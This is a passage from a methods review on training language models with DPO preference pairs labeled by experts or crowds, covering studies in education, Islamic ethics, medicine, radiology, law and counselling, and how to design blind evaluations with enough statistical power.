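At least two thirds of the pairs therefore compare a teaching assistant's text with a machine's. The assistant had read both suggestions and judged them inadequate, so these labels are more trustworthy than a developer's assumption that human text is always better. The model could still lower its loss partly by learning the staff's writing style, but that matters less here than it would in medicine, because sounding like the course staff was one of the aims.

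Beating GPT-4o in the blind test shows that a suggestion was better than GPT-4o's, but not that it was good enough to send. In most rounds in the table, the staff wrote more than half the comments themselves. The shares are too noisy to show a trend, because each problem had a single grader and no problem appeared twice.

An automatic grader scored the DPO model's comments higher overall than the staff's, 0.72 to 0.68. But for suggesting improvements, the DPO model's comments scored only 0.16, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's and 0.32 for the staff's. The model may have learned to write accurate, friendly comments that give students less guidance on what to do next.

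*PERSA* (2026) reports a wider margin with reinforcement learning. In a blind survey, instructors and students preferred the trained model's imitation of a professor's programming feedback to an untuned model's by 83.6% to 14.6%. An untuned model is a weak baseline, so this result is only weak evidence about preference training.

Woodrow and colleagues give good evidence that training a small model on a particular staff's choices and corrections can make it more useful to that staff. Their evidence that DPO improved on SFT is only suggestive, and they collected no crowd labels.

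### What expert pairs add to expert answers

To measure what expert pairs contribute, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on those pairs. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Over about a year, seven scholars wrote questions designed to expose answers that conflicted with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. For example, a question about organ donation might need an answer that separates what Islamic scholars broadly agree on from what they dispute.

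For each question, the scholars saw answers from three models and marked each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. If any was unacceptable, they supplied a better answer by writing it, editing a model's answer or approving one. This produced 2,782 answers for supervised fine-tuning and 5,386 preference pairs.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, all with SFT and DPO on large general datasets. The second version's SFT data also included the scholars' answers. The third version had those answers too, and its DPO data included the scholars' pairs. The paper calls the second version "SFT-Only", which is misleading because it also went through general DPO. Comparing the second and third versions therefore tests whether adding expert pairs to general DPO data helps, not whether DPO improves on SFT.

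The three scholars who led the work judged answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Tie | Both fail | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs. expert answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 0.18 |
| Baseline vs. expert answers and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 0.15 |
| Expert answers vs. expert answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 0.04 |

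The expert answers clearly helped. The preference pairs may have added a little, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .166). The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the true split were the observed 28.0% to 20.9%, a study would need about 290 questions with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This comparison had only about 112 questions with a majority verdict, including ties.

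The judges barely agreed on which of the two expert-trained models was better (kappa 0.04). Two preferred the one trained with the pairs, by 13 and 9 percentage points. The paper describes the direction as consistent across all three judges, but the third very slightly preferred the other model, 10.7% to 10.0%.

Length makes the large gain over the baseline harder to interpret. The baseline's answers averaged 152 words, while those of the two expert-trained models averaged 340 and 335, and longer answers tended to win. Some of the extra length was intentional, because the framework asks for context and for competing scholarly positions. But the judges had designed that framework and supervised the writing of the training answers, and they could often have guessed which model was which from length alone. Length can't explain the small difference between the two expert-trained models. Adding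 the preference pairs mainly removed extreme lengths, cutting the longest answer from 2,188 words to 913.

Sencar and colleagues also found signs that the pairs had made some answers worse. One judge found that both the baseline and the model with the pairs had failed on 16 questions, but on 10 of these the same judge had preferred the model without the pairs to the baseline. For a second judge, this was true of 6 of 21 questions. For the third, most failures occurred with or without the pairs. Because the judgments were so inconsistent, some of the apparent damage may be noise.

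The benefit may have been small because the pairs mostly repeated the SFT data. The chosen response was written by an expert in 91% of the pairs and by a machine in the other 9%, and the model had already trained on such expert answers. Pan and colleagues' derivation suggests that DPO on such pairs can behave much like further SFT, but they assume that the rejected answers come from the model being trained, and here they came from several models.

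Another possible explanation is dilution, since the expert pairs made up only 2.8% of the 195,000 pairs in the DPO stage. But rarity alone is not a convincing reason, because the scholars' answers made up less than 0.1% of the SFT examples and still had a large effect. DPO also used a learning rate one fifteenth as high, so each pair may have changed the model less than each answer did. Repetition seems more likely, though the experiment can't separate it from dilution. A better test of expert comparisons would have the scholars choose between two answers from the model already trained on their writing.

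General abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the three versions scored 56.3%, 56.0% and 56.1%.

### Medical tasks with an answer key

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) found clearer gains from DPO over SFT in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with SFT, then trained the best version of each further with DPO. We therefore know which model DPO started from, unlike in the Stanford study.

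The table gives scores before training, after SFT and after DPO. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Chosen over rejected | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a urinary infection (F1) | Physicians' label over the other label | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer exam questions (accuracy) | Answer key over a random wrong option | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
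| Summarize hospital notes (1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary over Llama 2's | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient (F1) | One physician's label over the other label | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | One physician's label over the other label | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The paper reports Mistral's SFT score on who should answer as 0.52 in its abstract and 0.58 in its results section. DPO improved the score whichever figure is correct.

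The exam questions provide the best evidence because the models had to answer in their own words and at least two physicians graded every answer, agreeing 97% of the time. Llama 3's score rose from 28% to 36% on 410 questions, or about 33 more correct answers. The rejected responses were wrong options from the exam rather than the model's own errors. Exam writers choose wrong options that are tempting, which may be why training on them helped.

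The result for summaries is much weaker. GPT-4 both wrote the chosen summaries and graded the results. A model that learned to write more like GPT-4 than like Llama 2 would probably score higher even if physicians found its summaries no more useful. The gains from DPO were also small, at 0.13 and 0.10 points.

Savage and colleagues suggest that models learn word associations from SFT, while DPO helps them learn complex patterns more deeply by contrasting good and bad examples. That explanation doesn't fit the patient messages well. The only possible replies were "physician" and "medical assistant", so the rejected label added no information, as in Feng and Yang's test with two labels.

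DPO did improve decisions about who should answer, but the gain probably came from its extra training and broader search for settings. The researchers tried four learning rates for SFT, then combined the same four with three values of beta for DPO, for a total of 12 settings. DPO training also started from the SFT model. Giving the SFT model another round of training and an equally broad search would show how much of the gain required DPO. This matters in practice because DPO used two to four times as much computing time.

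The study supports using DPO after SFT for some medical tasks, but it doesn't test expert preferences, because no physician compared two responses to make any of the pairs. Of the 10,195 training examples, 8,595 came from the exam's answer key or from GPT-4. For the other 1,600, physicians assigned a category, and a single physician labeled all the patient messages. The researchers left out ambiguous messages, where a second physician would most likely have disagreed.

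Preference pairs drawn from charted decisions and model output can also do harm, as in the infertility study by Liu and colleagues.

### Gains from pairs that nobody compared

Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, used the radiologist's report on each chest X-ray as the chosen response and a randomly selected report on another X-ray as the rejected one. A radiologist with 15 years of experience then compared 100 pairs of reports, one from before this training and one from after, and preferred the new report in 33 pairs and the old one in 7, with 60 ties.

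Why random rejections might help is easier to see with some algebra. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a radiologist writes report $y$ for X-ray $x$, and $p(y)$ how common that report is across all X-rays. The chosen report comes from the first distribution and the rejected one from the second. If we see two reports, $a$ and $b$, without knowing which is which, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

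$$\frac{P(a\succ b\mid x)}{P(b\succ a\mid x)} = \frac{p(a\mid x)\,p(b)}{p(b\mid x)\,p(a)}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, these odds correspond to a reward of

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

plus a constant for each X-ray, which doesn't affect DPO. The reward is high for a report that is much more common for this X-ray than for X-rays in general. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 60% of reports on similar X-rays and 50% of all reports. By the same formula it is worth only 0.18. A finding that appears in 30% of reports on similar X-rays but 1% of all reports is worth 3.4. DPO on random pairs should therefore push the model away from stock phrases and towards specific findings, which fits the more detailed reports that the researchers observed.

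More detailed reports aren't always accurate. One of the paper's examples mentions a large fluid collection beside the right lung, and then a small to moderate one in the same place. The gains also depended on where the X-rays came from. The main automatic score for the model that the radiologist reviewed rose from 0.746 to 0.790 on one of the large collections used for training, but fell from 1.201 to 1.164 on reports from Indiana University, which follow a different style.

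Samokhin and colleagues' study shows that a specialist can prefer a model's output after DPO even when the training data contains no human preferences. But they didn't test further SFT as a control, so the study can't show that DPO caused the specialist's preference.

Cost explains much of the interest in building preference pairs without experts. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) calls rankings by radiologists prohibitively expensive and ranks reports with automatic scores instead. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes similar work, including a method that retrieves both reports in each preference pair from the training database. One of the nine versions of DPO that Kim and colleagues tested generates 20 answers to each question, then pairs the answer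 that has the most word overlap with the reference answer with the one that has the least. For hospital summaries, *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) builds its pairs from automatic checks of each claim. Specialists only judge 50 pairs of finished summaries at the end.

Legal researchers have made similar compromises. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) builds preference pairs automatically, partly because practicing lawyers are expensive. It uses court decisions with their original citations as chosen responses and copies with corrupted citations as rejected ones. The labels are reliable, but they teach a model only about citations.

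For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics, and an AI model used them to score responses to questions without a checkable answer. A human annotator then checked each pair of responses, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic ranking. Annotators could reject a pair but not reverse its ranking, so the dataset contains no cases where a person overruled the scoring. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared its AI judge with three others. The ranking stayed the same in 91.7% of the resulting pairs and reversed in only 1.2%. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but the four models could still agree on a legal mistake that a lawyer would catch.

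For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 real comparisons from 51 lawyers, slightly more comparisons than in the average round of the Stanford study. But these cover only 30 tasks, so a model trained on them might not learn much about other legal work.

A preference dataset can even label the expert's answer as the rejected one. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) wanted a chatbot that would comfort anxious patients. Doctors on medical websites often reply briefly, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the replies in a more soothing tone. They marked the rewrites as chosen and the doctors' originals as rejected.

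Another language model scored the results for empathy, comfort and reassurance. The average score was 0.54 before training, 0.64 with a prompt alone, 0.64 after SFT and 0.67 after DPO. Word overlap with the doctors' replies was lower after DPO than after SFT (23.8 against 27.3), as expected when training pushes the model away from the doctors' wording. Lower overlap doesn't prove that the advice became less accurate, but if the rewriting introduced a medical error, DPO would train the model to prefer the error to the doctor's original.

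In other cases, only the earlier stages of training are specialized. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car-repair model trained on specialized text and specialized SFT examples, then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The model answered 45.3% of 876 repair questions correctly, compared with 36.5% for a general model of the same size. The researchers say that UltraFeedback isn't specific to cars and leave an automotive preference dataset to future work. Calling this a "domain-specific model trained with DPO" could easily give the false impression that mechanics supplied the preferences.

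### Counselling, where the judge and the prompt matter

Counselling questions rarely have a single correct answer, so comparisons by therapists would be especially useful. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, used experts mainly to define what counts as a good response. Specialists in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles, such as showing empathy and supporting the client's autonomy. GPT-4o then scored responses from 20 models against these principles. The researchers created 34,329 training pairs from responses whose average scores differed by at least one point on a five-point scale.

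Two psychotherapists checked 200 of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 92% of them and the other on 85%, about as often as the therapists agreed with each other (87%). But the dataset left out close calls, where experts are most useful.

The next table shows how often GPT-4o judged Llama 3.1 8B's responses better than its own. In iterative DPO, Llama wrote new responses during training, and a reward model chose the best and worst to form new preference pairs.

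| Training | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

The small model matched GPT-4o when their responses were similar in length, although it had seemed well ahead after ordinary DPO. Training under that length limit still improved the model by about 31 points. It is uncertain whether therapists would see as large an improvement, because GPT-4o judged the responses by the same principles it had used to label the training data. The table also doesn't include an SFT model trained on the chosen responses.

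Testing reward models against GPT-4o's labels doesn't show how well they match therapists' judgment. The reward models matched GPT-4o's labels on about 98% of the held-out pairs, while the therapists had matched such labels only 88.5% of the time on average. The models had therefore learned GPT-4o's judgment, including the parts therapists dispute. Adding the counselling pairs to a general preference dataset raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 81.7% to 97.5%, but GPT-4o had labeled those test pairs too.

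*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) includes the SFT control that Zhang and colleagues lacked, and it also tests a plain instruction in the prompt. It covers motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. When a client resists, the counsellor should keep the goal in view without arguing. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on these two qualities, with 50% meaning no difference.

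| Version of Qwen3-8B | Keeping to the goal | Attunement to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 35% | 52% |
| DPO, rejected responses give in to the client | 52% | 53% |
| DPO, rejected responses confront the client | 40% | 61% |

When the rejected responses were confrontational, DPO made the model more attuned to clients but less persistent. DPO beat SFT on attunement, while the difference in persistence was small enough to be due to chance. But the instruction alone, with no training, produced far more attunement than any of the trained versions. A developer should try a good prompt before paying for expert pairs, and use it as the baseline that the trained model has to beat.

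The choice of rejected responses also mattered. When the rejected responses were ones that gave in, training left the model about where it had started. If therapists label such pairs, the developer should know which failure each rejected response represents, because the same chosen answers can change a model in different ways depending on the responses they are paired with.

### The missing test of expert against crowd labels

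No published study appears to have trained one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels of the same pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference comes closest by comparing annotator pools, but the pools labeled different prompts.

MultiPref has the necessary data, with two expert and two crowd labels on each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models but drew one of the four labels at random for each pair, which mixed the two groups. Jha measured the disagreement between experts and crowd workers but did not train a model. Few other datasets would work. Jha examined two more and found that PRISM had only one participant per conversation and that HelpSteer2 has combined scores that don't identify the annotators.

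A researcher could run a first version of the experiment on MultiPref at little cost. For each comparison, they would draw one expert label and one crowd label, dropping the pair if either was a tie. They would then train three copies of the same model on the same pairs with the same settings, one using the expert labels, one using the crowd labels, and one using the other expert's labels. If the two expert-trained models differed from each other as much as they differed from the crowd-trained one, the cause would be individual variation, not expertise. Each version would need several runs, since chance alone can make two runs differ.

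New experts should judge correctness and intended users should judge clarity, since using only experts would favor the model that had learned experts' tastes. The test would also need about 780 comparisons with a clear winner to reliably detect a 55% to 45% split, and about 4,900 to detect a 52% to 48% split.

Using only pairs from models of very different quality wouldn't reduce disagreement between experts and crowd workers much. Jha found that the expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of items when the two models were closely matched and 51% when they were far apart, with ties and a tie-breaking rule included.

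A null result on MultiPref would leave the main question open, because its prompts are general and its experts may not differ much from its crowd workers. A more informative experiment might use 2,000 pairs of answers about medicines. At the prices assumed earlier, labeling each pair once would cost $22,000 with pharmacists and $2,000 with crowd workers. Training one model on each set of labels would show whose labels are better. Training a third model on $22,000 worth of crowd labels, covering more pairs, would show which kind of label is the better use of the same budget. The researchers should report results for ordinary and misleading questions separately, because the better choice may differ between them.

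### The studies compared

None of the studies in the table compares expert labels with crowd labels. The last two columns show whether each study compares DPO with SFT, and whether experts created the preference pairs by comparing responses.

| Study | Chosen over rejected | Main result | DPO against SFT? | Expert comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodrow and colleagues, course feedback | Staff's choice or own text over suggestions | Staff preferred DPO to GPT-4o, 56.8% to 40.2% | Indirectly; starting model unclear | Partly; staff text was chosen in at least two thirds of pairs |
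| Sencar and colleagues, Islamic ethics | Mostly expert-written answers over answers judged unacceptable | Three scholars preferred the model with pairs, 28.0% to 20.9% (p = .166) | No; tests adding expert pairs to general DPO | In a small part; 91% of chosen answers were expert-written |
| Savage and colleagues, clinical tasks | Right label, exam answer or GPT-4 summary over an alternative | Exam accuracy rose from 28% to 36% and from 33% to 40% | Yes, without further SFT as a control | No |
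| Liu and colleagues, infertility | Built from charted decisions and model output | At least one correct diagnosis fell from 87.5% to 41.3% | Yes, without further SFT as a control | No |
| Yang and colleagues, psychiatric grading | Evaluations with the grade a clinician picked over the rest | Exact match with experts' grades rose from 64% to 79% | Yes, but with new data at the DPO stage | Yes, for a model that grades consultations |
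| Samokhin and colleagues, chest X-rays | The right report over a random one | One radiologist preferred DPO, 33 to 7, with 60 ties | Before and after only | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, counselling | Responses GPT-4o scored higher over lower | Wins against GPT-4o rose from 18.5% to 49.3% at similar length, with GPT-4o as judge | No | No; two therapists checked 200 pairs |
| *Rolling With Resistance*, counselling | Good responses over ones that confront the client | 61% wins on attunement, against 52% for SFT and 81% for a prompt | Yes | Not a test of expert labels |
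| Tsai and Chen, patient questions | AI rewrites over doctors' replies | Emotional support scored 0.67, against 0.64 for SFT, with an AI judge | Yes | No; doctors' replies were rejected |
| Kumar and colleagues, car repair | General preference data | 45.3% correct, against 36.5% for a general model | No | No |

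## Judging whether the trained model is better

A developer can test a newly trained model with the direct comparison that most published studies lack. The model must be able to fail the test, so the developer should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. This applies, for example, to a model that answers questions about medicines and was trained on DPO pairs labeled by pharmacists.

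### A test procedure

1. Write down the rule for accepting the model. For example, the DPO model must beat the SFT model in a blind comparison, give no more dangerous answers, and lose no more than one point on general benchmarks.
2. Collect new prompts once the training data is final. They should resemble what users ask, including easy questions. Prompts that helped the developer choose between saved versions of the model are no longer new.
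3. Have the SFT model and the DPO model answer every prompt, with the settings users will get. To learn whether DPO itself helped, give the SFT model further training on the chosen answers first.
4. Hide which model wrote which answer, and shuffle the order separately for each prompt.
5. Ask pharmacists who did not label the training pairs to choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both fail".
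6. Check facts, safety and general abilities separately.

Sencar and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their study of Islamic ethics. The scholars wrote 150 test prompts after finishing the training data, but six were still close rephrasings of training prompts. A developer should search for such near-duplicates and remove them.

Evaluators should compare the two models directly, because comparing each one with a baseline can mislead. In that study, the model trained without expert pairs beat the baseline by a wider margin but did slightly worse in the direct comparison.

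The "both fail" option lets judges distinguish two failed answers from two equally good ones. Without it, a judge who sees both models approve ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin has to call a tie or choose the more polite of two wrong answers. A DPO model that wins on 30% of prompts and loses on 20% looks promising, unless both models fail on most of the other 50%.

Experts may also prefer an answer that contains an error, so a separate pharmacist should list the factual errors in each answer without choosing a preferred one. Dangerous errors are rare, so testing for them takes many prompts. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 safety prompts, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time.

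### Choosing the judges

Judges who wrote the standard may prefer answers that match their own taste. The three scholars who judged the answers for Sencar and colleagues had also led the work on the ethical framework and written the test prompts. The researchers checked whether each scholar chose the expert-trained models more often on their own prompts than on the other scholars' prompts. One did, choosing them in 50% of judgments on their own prompts and 21% on the others'. The other two chose them less often on their own prompts.

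The first scholar's prompts seem to have suited the trained models. On those prompts, the other two judges preferred the model trained on expert answers to the baseline 94% and 82% of the time, while the first scholar preferred it only 64% of the time. But this check can't detect a taste that all three scholars share. To detect one, a developer needs qualified outside judges who receive the written standard but had no part in writing it. If only the standard's creators prefer the new model, it has probably learned their taste.

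Independent experts will still disagree, and how often they do depends heavily on the task. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues found that a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports 67% to 95% agreement between physicians across five kinds of clinical task.

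*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a given criterion. Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely have reduced this disagreement. Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

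Missing information or ambiguous wording in a prompt raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer can therefore reduce disagreement by including the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines in the prompt, but only slightly, because such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. If real users leave these details out, some test prompts should too, and the instructions should tell judges whether a good answer asks for them.

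### When the longer answer wins

Yang and colleagues tested how much length affected the lawyers' choices. In their original data, the answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. They replaced the weaker answer in each of 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the better one, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

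If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the estimated win rate at equal length is the average of the two win rates, or 57.0%. Length accounts for half the difference between them, or 13.3 points. About two thirds of the better answer's original advantage over 50% was therefore associated with length, though the estimate is imprecise. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the new, longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

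The simplest remedy is to look only at pairs of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025) kept pairs that differed by no more than three tokens, which left only 100 to 250 of them. A developer who can't afford to lose so much data can fit a logistic regression to all the pairs instead, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does:

$$P(\text{DPO model wins}) = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 d)$$

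Here $d$ is the number of extra words in the DPO model's answer, $b_1$ measures how much each extra word helps, and $\sigma(b_0)$ is the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose the DPO model's answers are 80 words longer on average, and the regression gives $b_0$ = 0.2 and $b_1$ = 0.004. Then the model wins about 63% of the time with 80 extra words but only 55% at equal length. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 uses the same idea but adds a term for each prompt's difficulty. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) puts the number of prompts it needs at about 400 per comparison.

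The regression is unreliable if one model's answers are nearly always longer, because few pairs are then close to equal in length. It also treats every benefit of extra words as bias. If the DPO model writes more because it warns about bleeding and names a safer painkiller, removing the effect of length removes part of the improvement.

When answer length is part of the quality developers want, they can run the comparison twice, once with each model answering at its natural length and once with both answering in about 150 words, or whatever length suits the product. A model that wins only at its natural length may be adding useful detail or just padding. Pharmacists can tell which by marking the sentences a patient could do without.

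### How many prompts the test needs

Small differences take far more prompts to detect than most studies use. Leave out ties and double failures, and let $p$ be the share of the remaining prompts that the better model would win in the long run. The number of prompts with a winner that the test needs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

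For the 57.3% share of wins in the direct comparison by Sencar and colleagues, this formula gives the earlier figure of about 290 prompts with a winner. If half of all prompts have no winner, as in that study, judges have to compare answers to about 580 prompts. The last column of the table is for a two-sided test, which would also detect a decline.

| Better model's share of wins | Prompts with a winner | Total prompts if half have no winner | Prompts with a winner, two-sided test |
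|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 1,240 | 780 |
| 57.3% | 290 | 580 | 370 |
| 60% | 150 | 300 | 190 |
| 65% | 70 | 140 | 80 |
| 70% | 40 | 80 | 50 |

A study with 100 to 150 prompts would have only 50 to 75 with a winner. If a model's true share of wins on decided prompts is 57%, the study has between about a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of detecting its advantage, so a null result is only weak evidence against an advantage that small. The study can reliably detect an advantage only if the model wins around two thirds of the decided prompts. A positive result is also likely to exaggerate a small advantage. With 75 decided prompts, a model must win at least 46, or 61%, to pass the test, so a model whose true share is 57% can pass only if its share in the study is higher than that.

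Extra judges are a poor substitute for extra prompts, because judgments of the same two answers are not independent. If one answer contains an obvious error, three pharmacists will probably all reject it, and the second and third judgments add little information. When judgments of the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, $k$ of them are equivalent to about $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 450 judgments, three for each of 150 prompts, are equivalent to 225 independent ones.

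The choice of analysis can change the conclusion. The three scholars preferred the model with expert pairs in about 126 judgments and the other expert-trained model in 94. A test that treats these as 220 independent judgments gives a p-value of about .02. Sencar and colleagues instead took a majority vote on each prompt and got a p-value of .166, which is above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

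Some of that difference comes from the majority vote, which counts a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict. Averaging the votes on each prompt is better because it preserves how strongly the judges agreed. Repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their votes, then shows how much the result varies without treating votes on the same prompt as independent.

Getting one pharmacist's judgment on each of 580 prompts costs $6,380 at the earlier price of $11 per comparison. A developer should spread the prompts over many pharmacists, so that no single person's taste decides the result, and have a second pharmacist judge perhaps 100 of them to measure agreement.

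### Checking an automatic judge

A language model could judge the same prompts for a few dollars, but the developer should first compare it with the kind of expert it will replace, on the same kind of task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* compared eight language models with physicians. The table shows, for each task, how often the best of the three proprietary models agreed with the physicians' scores.

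| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% |
| Emergency room cases | 88% | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% |
| NEJM case conferences | 92% | GPT-5, 87% |
| Management cases | 95% | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% |

No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Gemini did as well as the physicians, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28% to 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a judge's good result on one medical task is not enough to trust it on another.

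*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, selects its automatic grader more carefully. It excludes any grader that gives too many unreadable or cut-off verdicts, or that repeats its verdict on fewer than 90% of items when it grades them again. The selected grader, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851 on a balanced F1 measure against the final physician labels, while two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

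This doesn't mean the grader was better than the physicians. The final labels resolve disagreements between physicians, so they are less noisy than any one person's labels. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, although they had an advantage if those labels were based partly on their own verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026) makes a fairer comparison on HealthBench by scoring both the grader and each physician against individual physicians' labels. The grader scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672.

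Raw agreement can also mislead when nearly all answers are alike. If 95% of answers about medicines are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with a pharmacist 95% of the time and miss every dangerous answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) encountered this problem with models whose answers were usually wrong.

An AI judge that usually agrees with experts can still exaggerate an improvement. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics, language models' ratings agreed with physicians' ratings but suggested a larger benefit. A preference for longer answers is one possible cause. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when people called two answers equal and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The judges also favored whichever answer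 came first, in every language and on every criterion.

The developer should therefore show the AI judge each pair of answers in both orders and have pharmacists judge a random sample of the same prompts. The developer should then check whether the judge and the pharmacists give the DPO model similar win rates on that sample. Comparing the judge with crowd workers instead is not enough, because AI judges tend to agree with them. If the judge and one of the two models come from the same company, the developer should repeat the test with a second judge from another company.

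Reference answers can help evaluate a model. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, compared 28 AI systems on 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays. Automatic scores based on clinicians' answers ranked the systems much as human raters did. But the 28 systems probably vary much more in quality than one model does before and after DPO, so a method that ranks them well may still miss the effect of training on a few thousand preference pairs.

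### Expert approval and real outcomes

Experts can prefer an answer that does not help the person who asked. In the infertility study, specialists did not prefer the model with the best automatic scores, and neither their preferences nor the scores show which model would help more patients.

The best evidence on this comes from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a large trial in Kenya by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant used GPT-4o with special instructions, not a model trained with DPO, but the trial measured both expert approval and patient outcomes.

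Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and judged the treatment plans more appropriate when the officer had the assistant (odds ratio 1.71). But patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the assistant but could easily have been due to chance, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

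Good advice may also go unused. When the assistant raised its most serious alerts, the experts judged 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. A blind comparison of answers can't reveal this problem, because the judges don't have to act on what they read.

Education has similar examples. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 graduate students revised essays after feedback from a teacher or an AI model. With step-by-step prompting, the AI's feedback scored higher for quality than the teachers', but students who received it did not improve their essays significantly more. Weidlich et al. (2025), in *Teacher peer or AI*, found that students considered teachers' feedback less fair and harder to accept than feedback from other students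 or an AI model, but the teachers' feedback produced the largest improvements and the AI's the smallest.

Expert approval and better results sometimes do go together. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants could accept, edit or reject an AI model's suggestions. Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than students whose feedback came from people alone, and they improved more when the assistants had accepted more suggestions. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* compares the overall effect to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The link with acceptance is weaker evidence than the overall effect, because the assistants may have accepted more suggestions for students who were likely to improve anyway.

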